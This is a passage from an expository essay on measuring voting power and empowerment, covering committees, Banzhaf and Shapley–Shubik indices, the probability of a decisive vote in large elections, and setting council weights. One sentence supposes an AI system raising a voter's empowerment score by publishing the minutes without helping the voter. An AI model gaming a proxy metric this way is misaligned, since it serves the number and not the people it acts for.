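The gap can be even wider outside voting. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011), by Heckel, Schober and Bossert, studies networks of on-off switches of the kind biologists use to model genes. It proves that an output can be highly sensitive to some inputs even though knowing those inputs reveals nothing about the output. For example, a staircase lamp may have one switch at the top and another at the bottom. Flipping either switch always changes the lamp, so each has one bit of empowerment if the other's position is known. If the other's position is unknown and equally likely to be up or down, each has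 zero. Voting rules can't behave this way, because an extra yes vote never turns a pass into a failure. A member with any chance of being pivotal therefore has more than zero bits.

### What the extra bits are worth

A's empowerment depends on who knows the other votes. If A votes without knowing them, and an observer later learns both the result and the other four votes, the observer can tell when the result reveals A's vote. This happens in 14 of the 16 combinations, so empowerment is 0.875 bits. If A instead sees the other votes first and the observer learns only the result, A can still only move the chance of passing between 1/16 and 15/16, so empowerment stays at 0.663 bits.

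In empowerment the observer is usually the agent itself, so publishing the other members' votes would raise A's empowerment from 0.663 to 0.875 bits.

However, publication wouldn't help A get proposals through. Under a yes-or-no rule, A can do no better than vote for the result A prefers, whatever the others have done. If A is equally likely to prefer yes or no, A gets that result 15 times out of 16, with or without publication. An AI system told to raise A's empowerment could still increase it by a third by distributing the minutes.

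Someone can choose between the two cases by accident, because the choice depends on when they calculate empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have a person and a robot act at the same time, and average over what the robot might do. Applying their definition to a simultaneous vote, with the other members in the robot's place, gives the figure for unknown votes. In a roll call where A votes last, the other votes are already part of the current state, so the same definition gives A either one bit or zero.

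Rules that make it harder to pass a proposal than to block it need a separate calculation when the other votes are unknown, because the formula above holds only for rules that treat yes and no alike. Under unanimity among three voters, β is 1/4: a member's yes vote passes a proposal one time in four, and a no vote never does. The formula would give 0.046 bits, but the true capacity is 0.145 bits, reached when the member votes yes about 38 per cent of the time. The capacity is higher because a passed proposal proves that the member voted yes, whereas under a symmetric rule neither result proves how the member voted. Simple majority among the same three voters gives 0.189 bits each, so switching from unanimity to majority doubles each member's β but raises their capacity by only about 30 per cent.

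### Control and informativeness

Diskin and Koppel (2010) were dissatisfied with existing measures of voting power because these depend on all coalitions being equally likely. In *Voting power: An information theory approach*, they proposed two measures that would also work when voters' choices depend on one another. A voter's control is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everyone else has voted. A voter's informativeness is the average amount by which learning that voter's vote alone reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

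If the votes are fair, independent coin flips, these are the two cases above. Once the others have voted, either the outcome is settled and no uncertainty is left, or it depends on the remaining vote and one bit of uncertainty is left. Diskin and Koppel (2014), in *The Measurement of Voting Power as a Special Case of the Measurement of Political Power*, use this argument to prove that control equals the Banzhaf measure. Informativeness equals the capacity when the other votes are unknown, provided the rule treats yes and no alike. A has a control of 0.875 and an informativeness of 0.663.

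The 2014 chapter starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's older definition of an agent's power as the difference between the chances of an outcome under two courses of action. For a single vote with fair coins, this difference is again β. Diskin and Koppel object that Dahl's measure doesn't distinguish an agent who can raise a chance from 0.8 to 1 from one who can raise it from 0.4 to 0.6. In bits, the two agents' capacities are 0.114 and 0.029, a factor of about four. The same effect favours the voter under unanimity. This effect is a good reason to use bits only if making an outcome certain is worth more than an equal increase in its chance that leaves it uncertain.

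They also object that Dahl ignores how likely the agent is to take each course of action. Someone who could make every driver switch to the left side of the road by threatening them with a sub-machine gun would have complete power on Dahl's definition, but Diskin and Koppel would give that person less because the threat is unlikely to be made. Like Dahl's definition, empowerment counts an option in full even if nobody will ever take it. Control and informativeness instead measure the information that people's actual voting sends.

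Diskin and Koppel's main example is a parliament of 101 seats that decides by majority, in which three parties hold 50, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party has a Banzhaf measure of one half. Diskin and Koppel then assume that the two large parties never agree and that the small party sides with each of them half the time. Under these assumptions, they calculate that the small party has a control of 1 and the large parties have a control of 0, which they consider plainly right.

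A control of zero correctly describes how the parties behave, but not what they could do. If the party with 50 seats voted with its rival, the two would have 99 votes and win. That would change the result whenever the small party had sided with the 50-seat party, which is half the time. So with the other votes known, the 50-seat party has an average empowerment of half a bit. Its control is zero only because its vote is perfectly predictable from its rival's. Its empowerment would also be zero if the rival reacted to every vote by taking the opposite side, since the two parties could then never vote together.

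### Votes that move together

The hardest case for these measures is one that Machover credits to George Wilmers. Five voters with one vote each decide by majority. Combinations with exactly two or three yes votes never occur, and the other twelve are equally likely. The majority always has at least four votes, so each voter's probability of being pivotal is zero. Yet Machover finds it absurd to call all five powerless when together they decide every outcome.

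Control is zero here as well. Diskin and Koppel answer that each voter has informativeness instead, because one vote predicts the result well. A voter who says yes belongs to one of six equally likely combinations: that voter alone, that voter with three of the other four (four combinations), or all five. The proposal passes in five of the six, so the informativeness is 1 − H(1/6), or 0.35 bits. Diskin and Koppel give 0.66, which corresponds to a vote that matches the result 15 times in 16. That figure would fit a variant in which close votes all become unanimous instead of being left out.

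Koster, Kurz and colleagues (2013), in *The Prediction Value*, reach a similar answer without using bits. Their measure is the chance that a proposal passes given that a member votes yes, minus the chance given that the member votes no. It equals the Banzhaf measure when everyone votes by flipping a fair coin, and in Wilmers' case it is 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. Koster and colleagues describe it as the value of knowing a member's decision in advance, and call it a measure of influence only when that member votes independently of the others.

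That condition is essential, as two stories from Diskin and Koppel show. In one, a voter is so persuasive that at least three of the other four always follow. In the other, the voter and a neighbour are so impressionable that they always copy the majority of the remaining three. Both stories rule out close votes and can produce the same probabilities, so no measure based on the probabilities alone can distinguish them. Diskin and Koppel accept this and conclude that there is no single right answer.

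Empowerment distinguishes the persuader from the copier because its channel describes what would happen if the voter acted differently. The persuader can produce either result at will, and so has one bit of empowerment. The copier has zero bits, because if the copier voted against the majority of the three, that majority and the obliging neighbour would still make at least three votes out of five. Calculating empowerment requires knowing who influences whom, which a record of past votes doesn't contain.

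Diskin and Koppel say that distinguishing control from informativeness settles a number of well-known paradoxes. That claim seems too strong. Machover describes a dictator, whose vote alone decides, and a dummy, whose vote never counts, who have very similar preferences. The two are on the winning side almost equally often, so Machover rejects success as a measure of influence when votes are correlated. If their votes always agree, Diskin and Koppel's measures fail in the same way. The outcome is known once the dummy has voted, so the dictator's control is zero. The dummy's control is also zero, and if they vote yes half the time, both have an informativeness of one bit. The dictator's empowerment, however, is one bit, and the dummy's is zero.

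A person without an effective vote can still have power, as in Koster and colleagues' example of a paramount leader who holds no vote but whom the official voters follow. The leader's Banzhaf measure is zero, but their empowerment is one bit if the voters always obey. Capturing this influence is an advantage of empowerment over a measure based only on the voting rule, though it shifts the subject from a priori voting power to the power people actually have.

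### Menus of outcomes

The known-votes case also appears in economics. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) measures a person's influence by their menu, the set of outcomes they can bring about by changing their reported preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. In a yes-or-no vote, a pivotal member's menu is {yes, no}, and any other member's menu contains only one outcome. The expected size of a member's menu is therefore one plus the probability that they are pivotal.

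The expected size of a voter's menu gives either classical index, depending on how we assume the other voters vote. If they vote by flipping fair coins, A's menu has 1.875 outcomes on average and B's has 1.125, and each is one plus that voter's Banzhaf measure. With the probabilities that underlie the Shapley–Shubik index, the expected sizes are 1.6 and 1.1.

The logarithm of the menu's size is the number of bits the person has when the other votes are known. With two outcomes, taking the logarithm makes no practical difference, since the average number of bits is exactly one less than the average menu size. With more outcomes, the two averages can compare people differently. For example, with four outcomes, one person might be able to choose among all four half the time and have no choice the rest of the time, while another can always choose between two. Both have an average of one bit,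 but their average menu sizes are 2.5 and 2.

A theorem by Basteck and Lojkine favours menu size over bits here. If every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely and a person's ranking is independent of everyone else's, their chance of getting their favourite outcome is their expected menu size divided by the number of outcomes. That is 62.5 per cent for the first person and 50 per cent for the second, even though their averages in bits are equal. For a yes-or-no vote, the theorem gives A a chance of 1.875/2 = 15/16, which matches Penrose's relation between power and being on the winning side.

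A third way to handle several outcomes is to keep the scale fixed. In *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019) change one member's ranking of the candidates at random, find how often the winner changes, and rescale so that a dictator always scores 1. A dictator choosing among eight candidates has a menu of eight and three bits of empowerment, while a dictator choosing between two has a menu of two and one bit. Both score 1 on this index. It is suitable for comparing members of different committees, but it doesn't reflect that a dictator has more to decide when there are more candidates.

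Using menus also addresses part of the objection that empowerment counts trivial differences. Economists who rank sets of options have long doubted that adding a red car to a set that already contains a blue one should count as more freedom. Basteck and Lojkine treat two outcomes as the same for a person who would be indifferent between them under every preference that person could have. Twenty lamps that the person could never care about then add nothing to the menu. This method still requires specifying which preferences the person could have, the same kind of assumption that Heitzig and Potham make when they list possible goals.

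In a committee everybody gets the same result, so the power to choose one's own outcome is also power over everyone else's. Basteck and Lojkine separate the two by looking at rules that assign one object to each person. If three people pick in turn, the first chooses from three objects, the second chooses from two, and the last has no choice. The first person's pick also decides which of two objects the second gets, and they count this as power over another.

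Their main result is that, with four or more people, no rule that is efficient and proof against manipulation by groups can both give everyone an unrestricted choice in at least some circumstances and prevent anyone from ever having more than minimal power over another person. Empowerment measured on the whole state of the world doesn't distinguish these two kinds of influence, and adds a person's influence over other people's objects to their influence over their own.

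Basteck and Lojkine restrict their method to rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Yes-or-no votes qualify, but most elections with three or more candidates don't, because they reward tactical voting. Felsenthal and Machover warned that bringing people's actual preferences into a measure of a priori power changes what is measured from who can get what to who does get what. Basteck and Lojkine reply that this happens only if one fixes the preferences of the person whose power is being measured. They fix everybody else's and let that person's vary, so the measure still describes what that person could do. To recover a priori power, they average the menu's size over assumed preferences for the others. The known-votes calculation does the same when it averages A's empowerment, which is one bit or zero, over the sixteen combinations.

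## Estimating one voter's influence in a large electorate

Averaging over the ways other people might vote requires assuming how likely each way is. In the five-member committee, this assumption has a moderate effect. A's chance of being pivotal is 0.875 if the others flip fair coins and 0.6 under the probabilities behind the Shapley–Shubik index. In an electorate of a million, one voter's chance of being pivotal is 1 in 1,250 under one defensible assumption and 1 in 1,000,000 under another. Under a third, which some writers have taken to be realistic, it is about 10⁻⁹⁰.

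Suppose a million people have voted yes or no in a referendum decided by simple majority, and one more person is about to vote. The last voter is pivotal only if the others have split 500,000 to 500,000, so β is the probability of that tie. Strictly, β stands for this probability only when each of the others votes by flipping a fair coin, but we use the same letter under the other assumptions about how they vote.

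### Fair coins

Let n be the number of other voters. If each votes by flipping a fair coin, all 2ⁿ combinations of their votes are equally likely. The number of combinations that tie is the number of ways to choose which half votes yes, n!/((n/2)!)². With four others, 6 of the 16 combinations tie, which gives the 0.375 already found for a committee of five equal members.

With a million others the factorials are too large to work with directly, but Stirling's approximation, k! ≈ √(2πk) × (k/e)ᵏ, gets round this. Writing n as 2k,

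(2k)!/(k!)² ≈ √(4πk) × (2k/e)²ᵏ / [2πk × (k/e)²ᵏ] = 2²ᵏ/√(πk)

Dividing by the 2²ᵏ possible combinations leaves

β ≈ 1/√(πk) = √(2/(πn))

In an electorate of a million voters, each person's β is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. Under Penrose's square-root law, β is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so an electorate a hundred times larger reduces β only tenfold.

The result is surprisingly high because coin flips produce very close elections. The number of yes votes averages 500,000 with a standard deviation of √n/2 = 500, so the yes share falls between 49.85 and 50.15 per cent more than 99 times in 100. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) point out in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that real elections of this size usually have much wider margins.

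### A known lean

Now suppose that each of the others votes yes with probability 0.51, still independently. Each tied combination then has probability 0.51⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ × 0.49⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ instead of 0.5¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Compared with fair coins, the chance of a tie shrinks by a factor of

(4 × 0.51 × 0.49)⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9996⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸⁷

and multiplying by 1/1,250 gives a β of about 10⁻⁹⁰. The expected number of yes votes has moved from 500,000 to 510,000 while the standard deviation is still 500, so a tie is now 20 standard deviations from the expected result.

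Toby Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, describes how this model has produced very different published estimates. In 2011 Jason Brennan applied it to an electorate the size of the American one in 2004, assumed a lean of 50.5 per cent, and got a chance of about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ that one vote would be decisive. Banzhaf's calculation uses the same model with a lean of exactly 50 per cent. Ord objects that Brennan's version assumes its conclusion, because anyone who is certain that the lean is 50.5 per cent is already certain that there will be no tie.

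In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, where about 2.46 million people voted, came down to a single vote in one province. That would be practically impossible if the probability of casting a decisive vote were as low as 10⁻⁹⁰. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) suspects that people who accept such numbers tend to have a low opinion of democracy to begin with, but the arithmetic is enough to reject the numbers whatever people's motives.

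### An uncertain share

The problem with the known-lean model is its certainty about the yes share, not the figure of 51 per cent. Nobody knows a million people's voting intentions to within a twentieth of a percentage point, so the model must also treat the yes share as uncertain.

Let f be the probability density of the yes share among the others, which measures how thickly the probability lies around each possible share. With n voters, the possible shares are 1/n apart. A tie takes up one such step at one half, so its probability is about the height of the density there multiplied by the width of the step:

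β ≈ f(½)/n

*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) uses this formula to compare models. If every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, the density is 1 everywhere and β is 1 in a million. Counting outcomes confirms this, because every number of yes votes from 0 to 1,000,000 is then equally likely and only one gives a tie. If the share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent, the same total probability covers a tenth of the range, so the density is 10 and β is 1 in 100,000.

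The same method works with a forecast. If a poll-based forecast puts the yes share at 51 per cent with a standard error of 2 points, and the errors follow a bell curve, the density at one half is about 17.6 and β is about 1 in 57,000. Treating the share as exactly 51 per cent would give about 10⁻⁹⁰, so allowing for the forecast's error makes β large enough that a person might consider it when deciding whether to vote.

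The formula also applies when each voter decides by flipping a fair coin. With a million voters, the yes share then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0005 and a height of about 798 at the centre. Dividing that height by a million gives 1 in 1,250 again. Using the coin-flip model for a million voters therefore means assuming that the result will almost certainly be within 0.15 percentage points of even, which people can easily mistake for having no opinion about the result.

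Gelman, Katz and Bafumi show that one voter's influence is almost the same when close elections lead to recounts and lawsuits. Suppose that the chance of a yes victory climbs gradually from 0 to 1 as the yes share crosses a disputed zone around one half. One extra yes vote then raises the chance of victory a little at every point in the zone instead of a lot at one point. Those small increases add up to the same total, so β is still f(½)/n as long as the forecast makes every yes share in the disputed zone about equally likely.

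Ord derives a lower limit on β by assuming only that the probability distribution over the yes share has a single peak. On at least one side of one half, the possible results then never become less likely as they approach the centre. The total probability on that side is at least p, the underdog's chance of winning. That side has n/2 possible results, so their average probability is at least 2p/n, and the central result must be at least as likely as the average. If the underdog has a 10 per cent chance in a referendum of a million voters, β is therefore at least 1 in 5 million. A β of 10⁻⁹⁰ remains possible only for someone who believes that the underdog has practically no chance.

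The limit can be very low when the result is practically certain in advance. In Gelman's example, 15 to 20 million Californians vote in a presidential election, and the chance of a tie there is much less than 1 in 20 million.

### Straffin's result

In Straffin's comparison, the two classical indices differ in whether the expected share of yes votes is known. Suppose that every voter says yes with the same probability p, independently once p is fixed. If p is known to be one half, a voter's chance of being pivotal is the Banzhaf measure. If p is unknown and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, that chance is the Shapley–Shubik index. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, credit the second formula to the game theorist Guillermo Owen.

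The five-member committee [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] provides a check. A is pivotal unless the other four all vote yes or all vote no, which has probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. At p = ½ this is 14/16, A's Banzhaf measure. Averaged over all values of p, p⁴ and (1 − p)⁴ are each 1/5, so the average probability is 3/5, A's Shapley–Shubik index. B is pivotal if A votes yes and the other three small members vote no, or the reverse, which has probability p(1 − p)³ + (1 − p)p³. At p = ½ this is 2/16, B's Banzhaf measure, and its average over p is 1/20 + 1/20 = 1/10, B's Shapley–Shubik index.

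Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, compares the two assumptions for simple majority with equal votes. With N voters in total, a voter's chance of being pivotal approaches √(2/(πN)) under the coin-flip assumption and is exactly 1/N under the other. For a million voters, the first is about 800 times the second.

The gap between the two models is even wider if a proposal needs two thirds of the votes. If voters flip fair coins, then by Kirsch's bound the chance that a million of them pass a proposal is below 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰⁰, so practically nobody is pivotal. If p is equally likely to take any value, the proposal passes about a third of the time and each voter's chance of being pivotal is still 1/N.

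Suppose a model treats voters as interchangeable, treats yes and no symmetrically, and extends to electorates of any size. Kirsch also proves, using a theorem of the probabilist Bruno de Finetti, that any such model is equivalent to drawing p at random from some distribution and letting everybody vote yes independently with probability p. Treating voters equally therefore doesn't settle which distribution p comes from.

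An unknown p also makes people's votes correlated, since one person's yes vote is evidence that p is high and that others will vote yes too. If p is equally likely to take any value, yes wins about three quarters of the time when a given person has voted yes and about one quarter of the time when that person has voted no. Koster and colleagues call the difference, here one half, the prediction value, and Häggström and colleagues call it the voter's effect. In a referendum with a million voters, this difference is half a million times the voter's chance of being pivotal.

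### Whether real elections follow the square-root law

If people voted by coin flip, large elections would be closer than small ones in percentage terms. An electorate a hundred times larger would typically have a percentage margin ten times smaller. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested this by fitting the curve c × nᵅ, where n is the number of voters, to the winning margins of elections of different sizes. The exponent α should be −0.5 under the square-root law and 0 if closeness does not depend on size.

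They first fitted the curve to the margin in every US state in every presidential election from 1960 to 2000, and the best-fitting exponent was −0.16 (standard error 0.03). They then fitted it to elections for state legislatures (1984–90), the US House of Representatives (1896–1992), the US Senate (1988–96) and European national parliaments and governments (1950–98), leaving out any race in which the loser got less than 10 per cent. Every exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and about −0.1 fitted the data as a whole. With that exponent, β is roughly proportional to 1/n⁰·⁹.

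In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. Under the coin-flip model, a Californian's chance of deciding their state's result is about 1/6 of a Vermonter's. With an exponent of −0.16, it is about 1/21.

This bears on Banzhaf's 1968 claim that the Electoral College gives citizens of large states too much power. A state's electoral votes grow roughly in proportion to its population, so if each resident's chance of deciding the state falls only with the square root of its size, residents of large states have more influence. Gelman and two other colleagues had estimated the chance of a decisive vote from forecasts available two months before each presidential election from 1952 to 1992. The chance hardly varied with the size of the state, though it was slightly higher in the smallest states, which get at least three electoral votes however few people live there.

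The square-root law fails because voters don't move independently. A recession or a scandal shifts millions of votes in the same direction, and such a swing doesn't average out however many people vote. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi checked this explanation with a simulation. They took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts, shifted every year's figures so that the national result was even, and grouped the districts at random into artificial states. This removed the national, regional and state swings and kept everything else. In the artificial states the best-fitting exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that the square-root law predicts.

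Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx show how little correlation between voters it takes to depart from the square-root law. In one of their models, voters sit at the ends of a branching tree, like a country divided into regions, towns and streets. Each branch adopts the opinion of the branch above it or, with some fixed probability, the opposite one. With ten branches at every fork, a 15 per cent chance of switching reproduces the exponent of −0.16. The square-root law returns only if the chance of switching exceeds about 34 per cent, at which point a street's opinion is only weakly related to its region's. They don't present the model as a realistic picture of voters, and it can't reproduce the actual size of the margins, but it does explain why the exponent can lie anywhere between 0 and −0.5.

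### How often one vote has decided an election

Direct evidence is scarce because ties are rare. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx report that none of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House in a century ended in a tie, but about 500 had a margin of less than 1,000 votes. A margin of up to 1,000 covers about 1,000 possible vote splits, and there is no reason for an exact tie to be much rarer than the other splits in that range. Dividing 500/20,000 by 1,000 gives an average chance of about 1 in 40,000 that a vote in a House election is decisive.

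In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2003) counted past votes that went to a candidate who tied or won by one vote. They found one such vote in every 89,000 in elections to Congress and one in every 15,000 in elections to state legislatures. The figure for Congress must come from very few elections, so it is not worrying that it differs from the 1 in 40,000 by about a factor of two. If every voter flipped a coin, the figure would be 1 in 400 in a district of 100,000 voters. Mulligan and Hunter also found that one-vote margins become rarer as elections grow.

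More recent counts are useful mainly as proof that such elections occur. Lucas (2026) cites Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, which lists 94 US elections between 2018 and 2025 with a margin of one vote, almost a third of them for state legislatures. This count can't be turned into a probability without the total number of elections held. Lucas also cites a database with 1,371 ties and 530 one-vote wins since 1992. One-vote wins ought to be about twice as common as ties, because with an odd number of votes either side can win by one, while an even number can tie in only one way, so such lists probably omit many one-vote wins.

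### Forecasts for presidential elections

A voter's chance of deciding a US presidential election is the chance that their state ties, multiplied by the chance that the state's electoral votes decide the election given that tie. The second probability is very small in Utah, for example, because if Utah is close enough to tie, the Democrat is almost certainly winning in a landslide and doesn't need its electoral votes.

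In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state-by-state forecasts from a week before the 2008 election to estimate an American voter's chance of deciding who became president. The chance was 1 in 60 million on average, and about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. If 130 million people voted by coin flip in a single national election, each would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of deciding it.

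The newest estimate is in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024). Based on the statistician Nate Silver's forecast, it put the chance that one vote would decide the election at about 1 in 3 million in Pennsylvania and 1 in 6 million in a typical swing state. A week before the election, with the race still close, Neyman repeated the calculation for Pennsylvania and got about 1 in a million.

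A reader of Neyman's post reached a similar figure by simulation. The reader expected 3.45 million votes for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania and 3.48 million for Donald Trump, with standard deviations of 80,000 and 90,000. In 10,000 simulated elections, the two were within 20,000 votes of each other 654 times. Dividing 0.0654 by 20,000 gives a 1 in 306,000 chance of a tie. The reader put the chance that a tied Pennsylvania would decide the presidency at 35 per cent, which makes the overall chance 1 in 874,000.

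With 99 per cent of votes counted, Trump led in Pennsylvania by about 129,000, and each candidate's total was within one standard deviation of the reader's expectation. One result can't show whether 1 in 3 million or 1 in 874,000 was the better estimate. The two differ because the forecasters allowed for different amounts of uncertainty and had different information at the time. They are within a factor of four of each other, whereas modelling votes as coin flips instead of treating the vote share as uncertain changes the answer by a factor of several hundred.

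### Elections with more than two candidates

*How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) examines how the chance of a tie in elections with several candidates depends on the voting rule. It begins with a model in which each of n voters independently picks a ranking of the candidates, with every ranking equally likely. Under most common rules, the chance of a tie then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does with two candidates. These rules include plurality, in which the candidate with the most first places wins; the Borda count, which gives points for every place in the ranking; and the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidates in turn. A three-way tie is much rarer under these rules, with a chance proportional to 1/n.

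Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by the number of head-to-head contests they win, is an exception. If majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each candidate wins one contest and all three tie. The chance of this does not shrink as the electorate grows. Unlike a tie among the other voters in a two-candidate election, such a tie need not make a voter pivotal, because each contest may be won by thousands of votes.

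Xia then lets each voter have a different distribution over rankings, chosen to make ties as likely or as unlikely as possible. For many common rules, ties are either impossible or have a chance that shrinks exponentially with n or as a power of n. This generalizes the contrast between fair coins and a known lean, since the chance shrinks as a power of n when voters' tendencies balance exactly and exponentially when they favour one candidate. But the voters still act independently once their distributions are fixed, so Xia's model doesn't include the shared uncertainty that produces chances near 1/n in real elections.

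In a collection of real ranking data, Xia found ties in 1.6 per cent of cases under the Borda count, 2.6 per cent under Copeland's rule and 31.3 per cent under the veto rule, which elects the candidate ranked last by the fewest voters. Many of these cases had more candidates than voters, so there were several candidates whom nobody ranked last, and the percentages can't be applied to national elections.

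In *The Impact of a Coalition*, Xia (2023) asks how likely it is that some group of B voters could change the winner by voting differently. When voters' rankings are random, the probability under many common voting rules grows in proportion to B/√n, where n is the number of voters, until it levels off. In an electorate of a million, there therefore starts to be a good chance that such a group exists when B is around 1,000.

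A bloc's estimated influence also depends mostly on the coin-flip assumption. If a bloc of 1,000 people votes together in a yes-or-no referendum and a million others flip coins, the bloc decides the result whenever the others' margin is below 1,000, which happens about 68 per cent of the time. If the others' yes share is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent, the bloc decides the result only 1 per cent of the time.

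### Whether a measure for judging rules has to fit the data

These findings bear on an older argument over whether a priori voting power is worth measuring. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected in 1999 to applying power indices to the European Union, because the indices ignore what the governments want. The indices give an alliance of the governments most and least in favour of European integration, without any of those in between, the same weight as an alliance of governments with similar views. The economist Max Albert went further in 2003, arguing that the theory of power indices makes no testable predictions and that political scientists can therefore ignore it.

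The philosopher Christian List agreed with Albert that the theory makes no predictions, but replied that it is a theory of measurement, which can be useful alongside theories that do predict. Felsenthal and Machover defend the measure by arguing that it is meant for judging voting rules in general, so it shouldn't depend on the details of particular elections. Leech justified the coin-flip assumption by arguing that every member is entitled to vote either way, so the members are entitled to produce any combination of votes, and each combination should count once.

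These replies answer the complaint about preferences fairly well. A constitution outlasts the governments that sign it, and a council's weights shouldn't change whenever a member state elects a new prime minister. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi accept this point, noting that nobody suggests giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes because their politics are far from the national average.

Their objection is that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating every combination of votes as equally likely, because many models treat voters alike and still allow their votes to be correlated. Some of these models give a β proportional to 1/√n and others 1/n. Leech's argument from rights gives no reason to prefer one of these models, since every voter is free to vote either way in all of them. Gelman and colleagues conclude that an a priori measure may ignore passing political circumstances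 but should not ignore a pattern that appears in every voting system they examined.

For large electorates this objection seems right. Voting power can't be calculated without probabilities, and the right to vote either way doesn't determine them. The objection is weaker for small bodies such as the EU's Council, because the data of Gelman and colleagues concern citizens voting within a state or country, not ministers voting in a council. For the upper stage, they simply assume that a state's influence is proportional to its electoral votes. The coin-flip model is also less extreme with a few dozen members, because it doesn't imply that every vote will be nearly tied.

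*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment that supports the indices in small groups. Participants held blocks of votes and bargained in supervised online chat rooms designed to exclude political pressures other than vote trading. Two standard indices matched the power the blocks turned out to have, while other indices and the plain share of votes did not. This is evidence that the indices describe power under the conditions they assume. It doesn't contradict the election data, because the experiment excluded the outside forces that cause national swings.

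### The same voter in bits

When the other votes are unknown, a voter's capacity is about 0.72β², as long as yes and no are equally likely to win. For a referendum with a million other voters, the four assumptions give these figures:

| Assumption about the others | β | Bits, other votes unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 1 in 1,250 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Yes share spread evenly from 45 to 55 per cent | 1 in 100,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
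| Yes share spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Independent voters with a known lean of 51 per cent | 10⁻⁹⁰ | about 10⁻⁹² |

The last figure comes from a separate calculation because yes is almost certain to win. The choice of assumption affects capacity even more than β, because β is squared in the capacity estimate. If the other voters flip fair coins, β is 800 times as high as when the yes share is spread over the whole range, and capacity is more than 600,000 times as high. The voting rule, the number of voters and the person's own options are the same in every row.

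An AI system that scores people's influence over a collective decision therefore needs a model of how everyone else will behave, and that model largely determines the score. A robot clearing a path for one person can mostly do without such a model, because the laser beam doesn't depend on other people's opinions. The score also depends on whether the model treats people's choices as independent. A designer might assume independence merely to make the calculation easier, but with a million voters that would overstate each person's influence or put it near zero.

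A good forecast raises a voter's empowerment, just as publishing the other votes raised A's in the committee. Suppose the yes share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent, and a pollster can predict it to the nearest whole per cent. In one election out of ten the pollster predicts 50 per cent, and each voter's β is then 1 in 10,000. In the other nine it is zero. The average β is still 1 in 100,000, but the average capacity is ten times what it was without the poll, because capacity depends on the square of β, and a few large values have a higher average square than many small ones with the same total. An AI system with good forecasts would therefore assign people more bits of empowerment than one with poor forecasts.

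The AI system and the voter may also have different information. Gelman and two colleagues argued in 1998 that a voter's chance of being decisive should come from forecasts, because forecasts represent what the voter can know before the election. An AI system might know much more. It could be nearly certain that the election will not be close and give the voter a score of almost zero, while the voter, going by the published polls, reasonably estimates a 1 in 57,000 chance of deciding it.

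## Setting voting weights to give each member the intended power

The calculations so far work out each member's power from a voting rule. People who design a council start instead with the power each member should have and look for a rule that provides it. Theorists call this the inverse problem.

Setting the weights takes four steps. The designers first choose a target share of power for each member. They then fix the quota, unless a law or constitution has already done so. Next, they search for weights that bring each member's power index close to its target. Finally, they measure the remaining gap, for example by adding up the absolute differences between the members' indices and their targets.

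Suppose three members should have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the power, and a proposal needs more than half the votes. Under the Banzhaf index, three members can split power in only four ways, ignoring who gets which share: 100–0–0, 50–50–0, 33–33–33 and 60–20–20. The closest to the target is 60–20–20, which weights of 50, 25 and 25 produce. It gives the first member 10 points too much and the second 10 points too little.

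Napel explains that an exact match between intended and actual power would be pure coincidence, because a body of a given size has a finite number of possible voting rules but infinitely many possible targets. Designers could get an exact match by drawing the quota at random before each vote. If the weights equal the targets and the quota is equally likely to fall anywhere between half and all of the total weight, the members' chances of being pivotal are exactly proportional to the targets, 50–30–20 in the example. Napel knows of no institution that does this.

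Adding members usually narrows the gap between the intended and achievable distributions of power, but not for every target. Alon and Edelman proved in 2010 that some distributions are far from any that a weighted rule can produce, however many members it has.

### Why the number of votes is a poor guide

When the council of the European Economic Community began work in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A resolution needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had a quarter of West Germany's votes with about 1/160 of its population, but its vote could never change the outcome. The other five members each had an even number of votes, so their yes votes could total 10 or 12 but never 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

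A quota of 11 would have removed the problem. Luxembourg would then have been pivotal whenever the other members cast exactly 10 yes votes, which happens in 6 of their 32 possible voting combinations. Its Banzhaf measure would have been 3/16, the same as Belgium's, although Belgium had twice as many votes.

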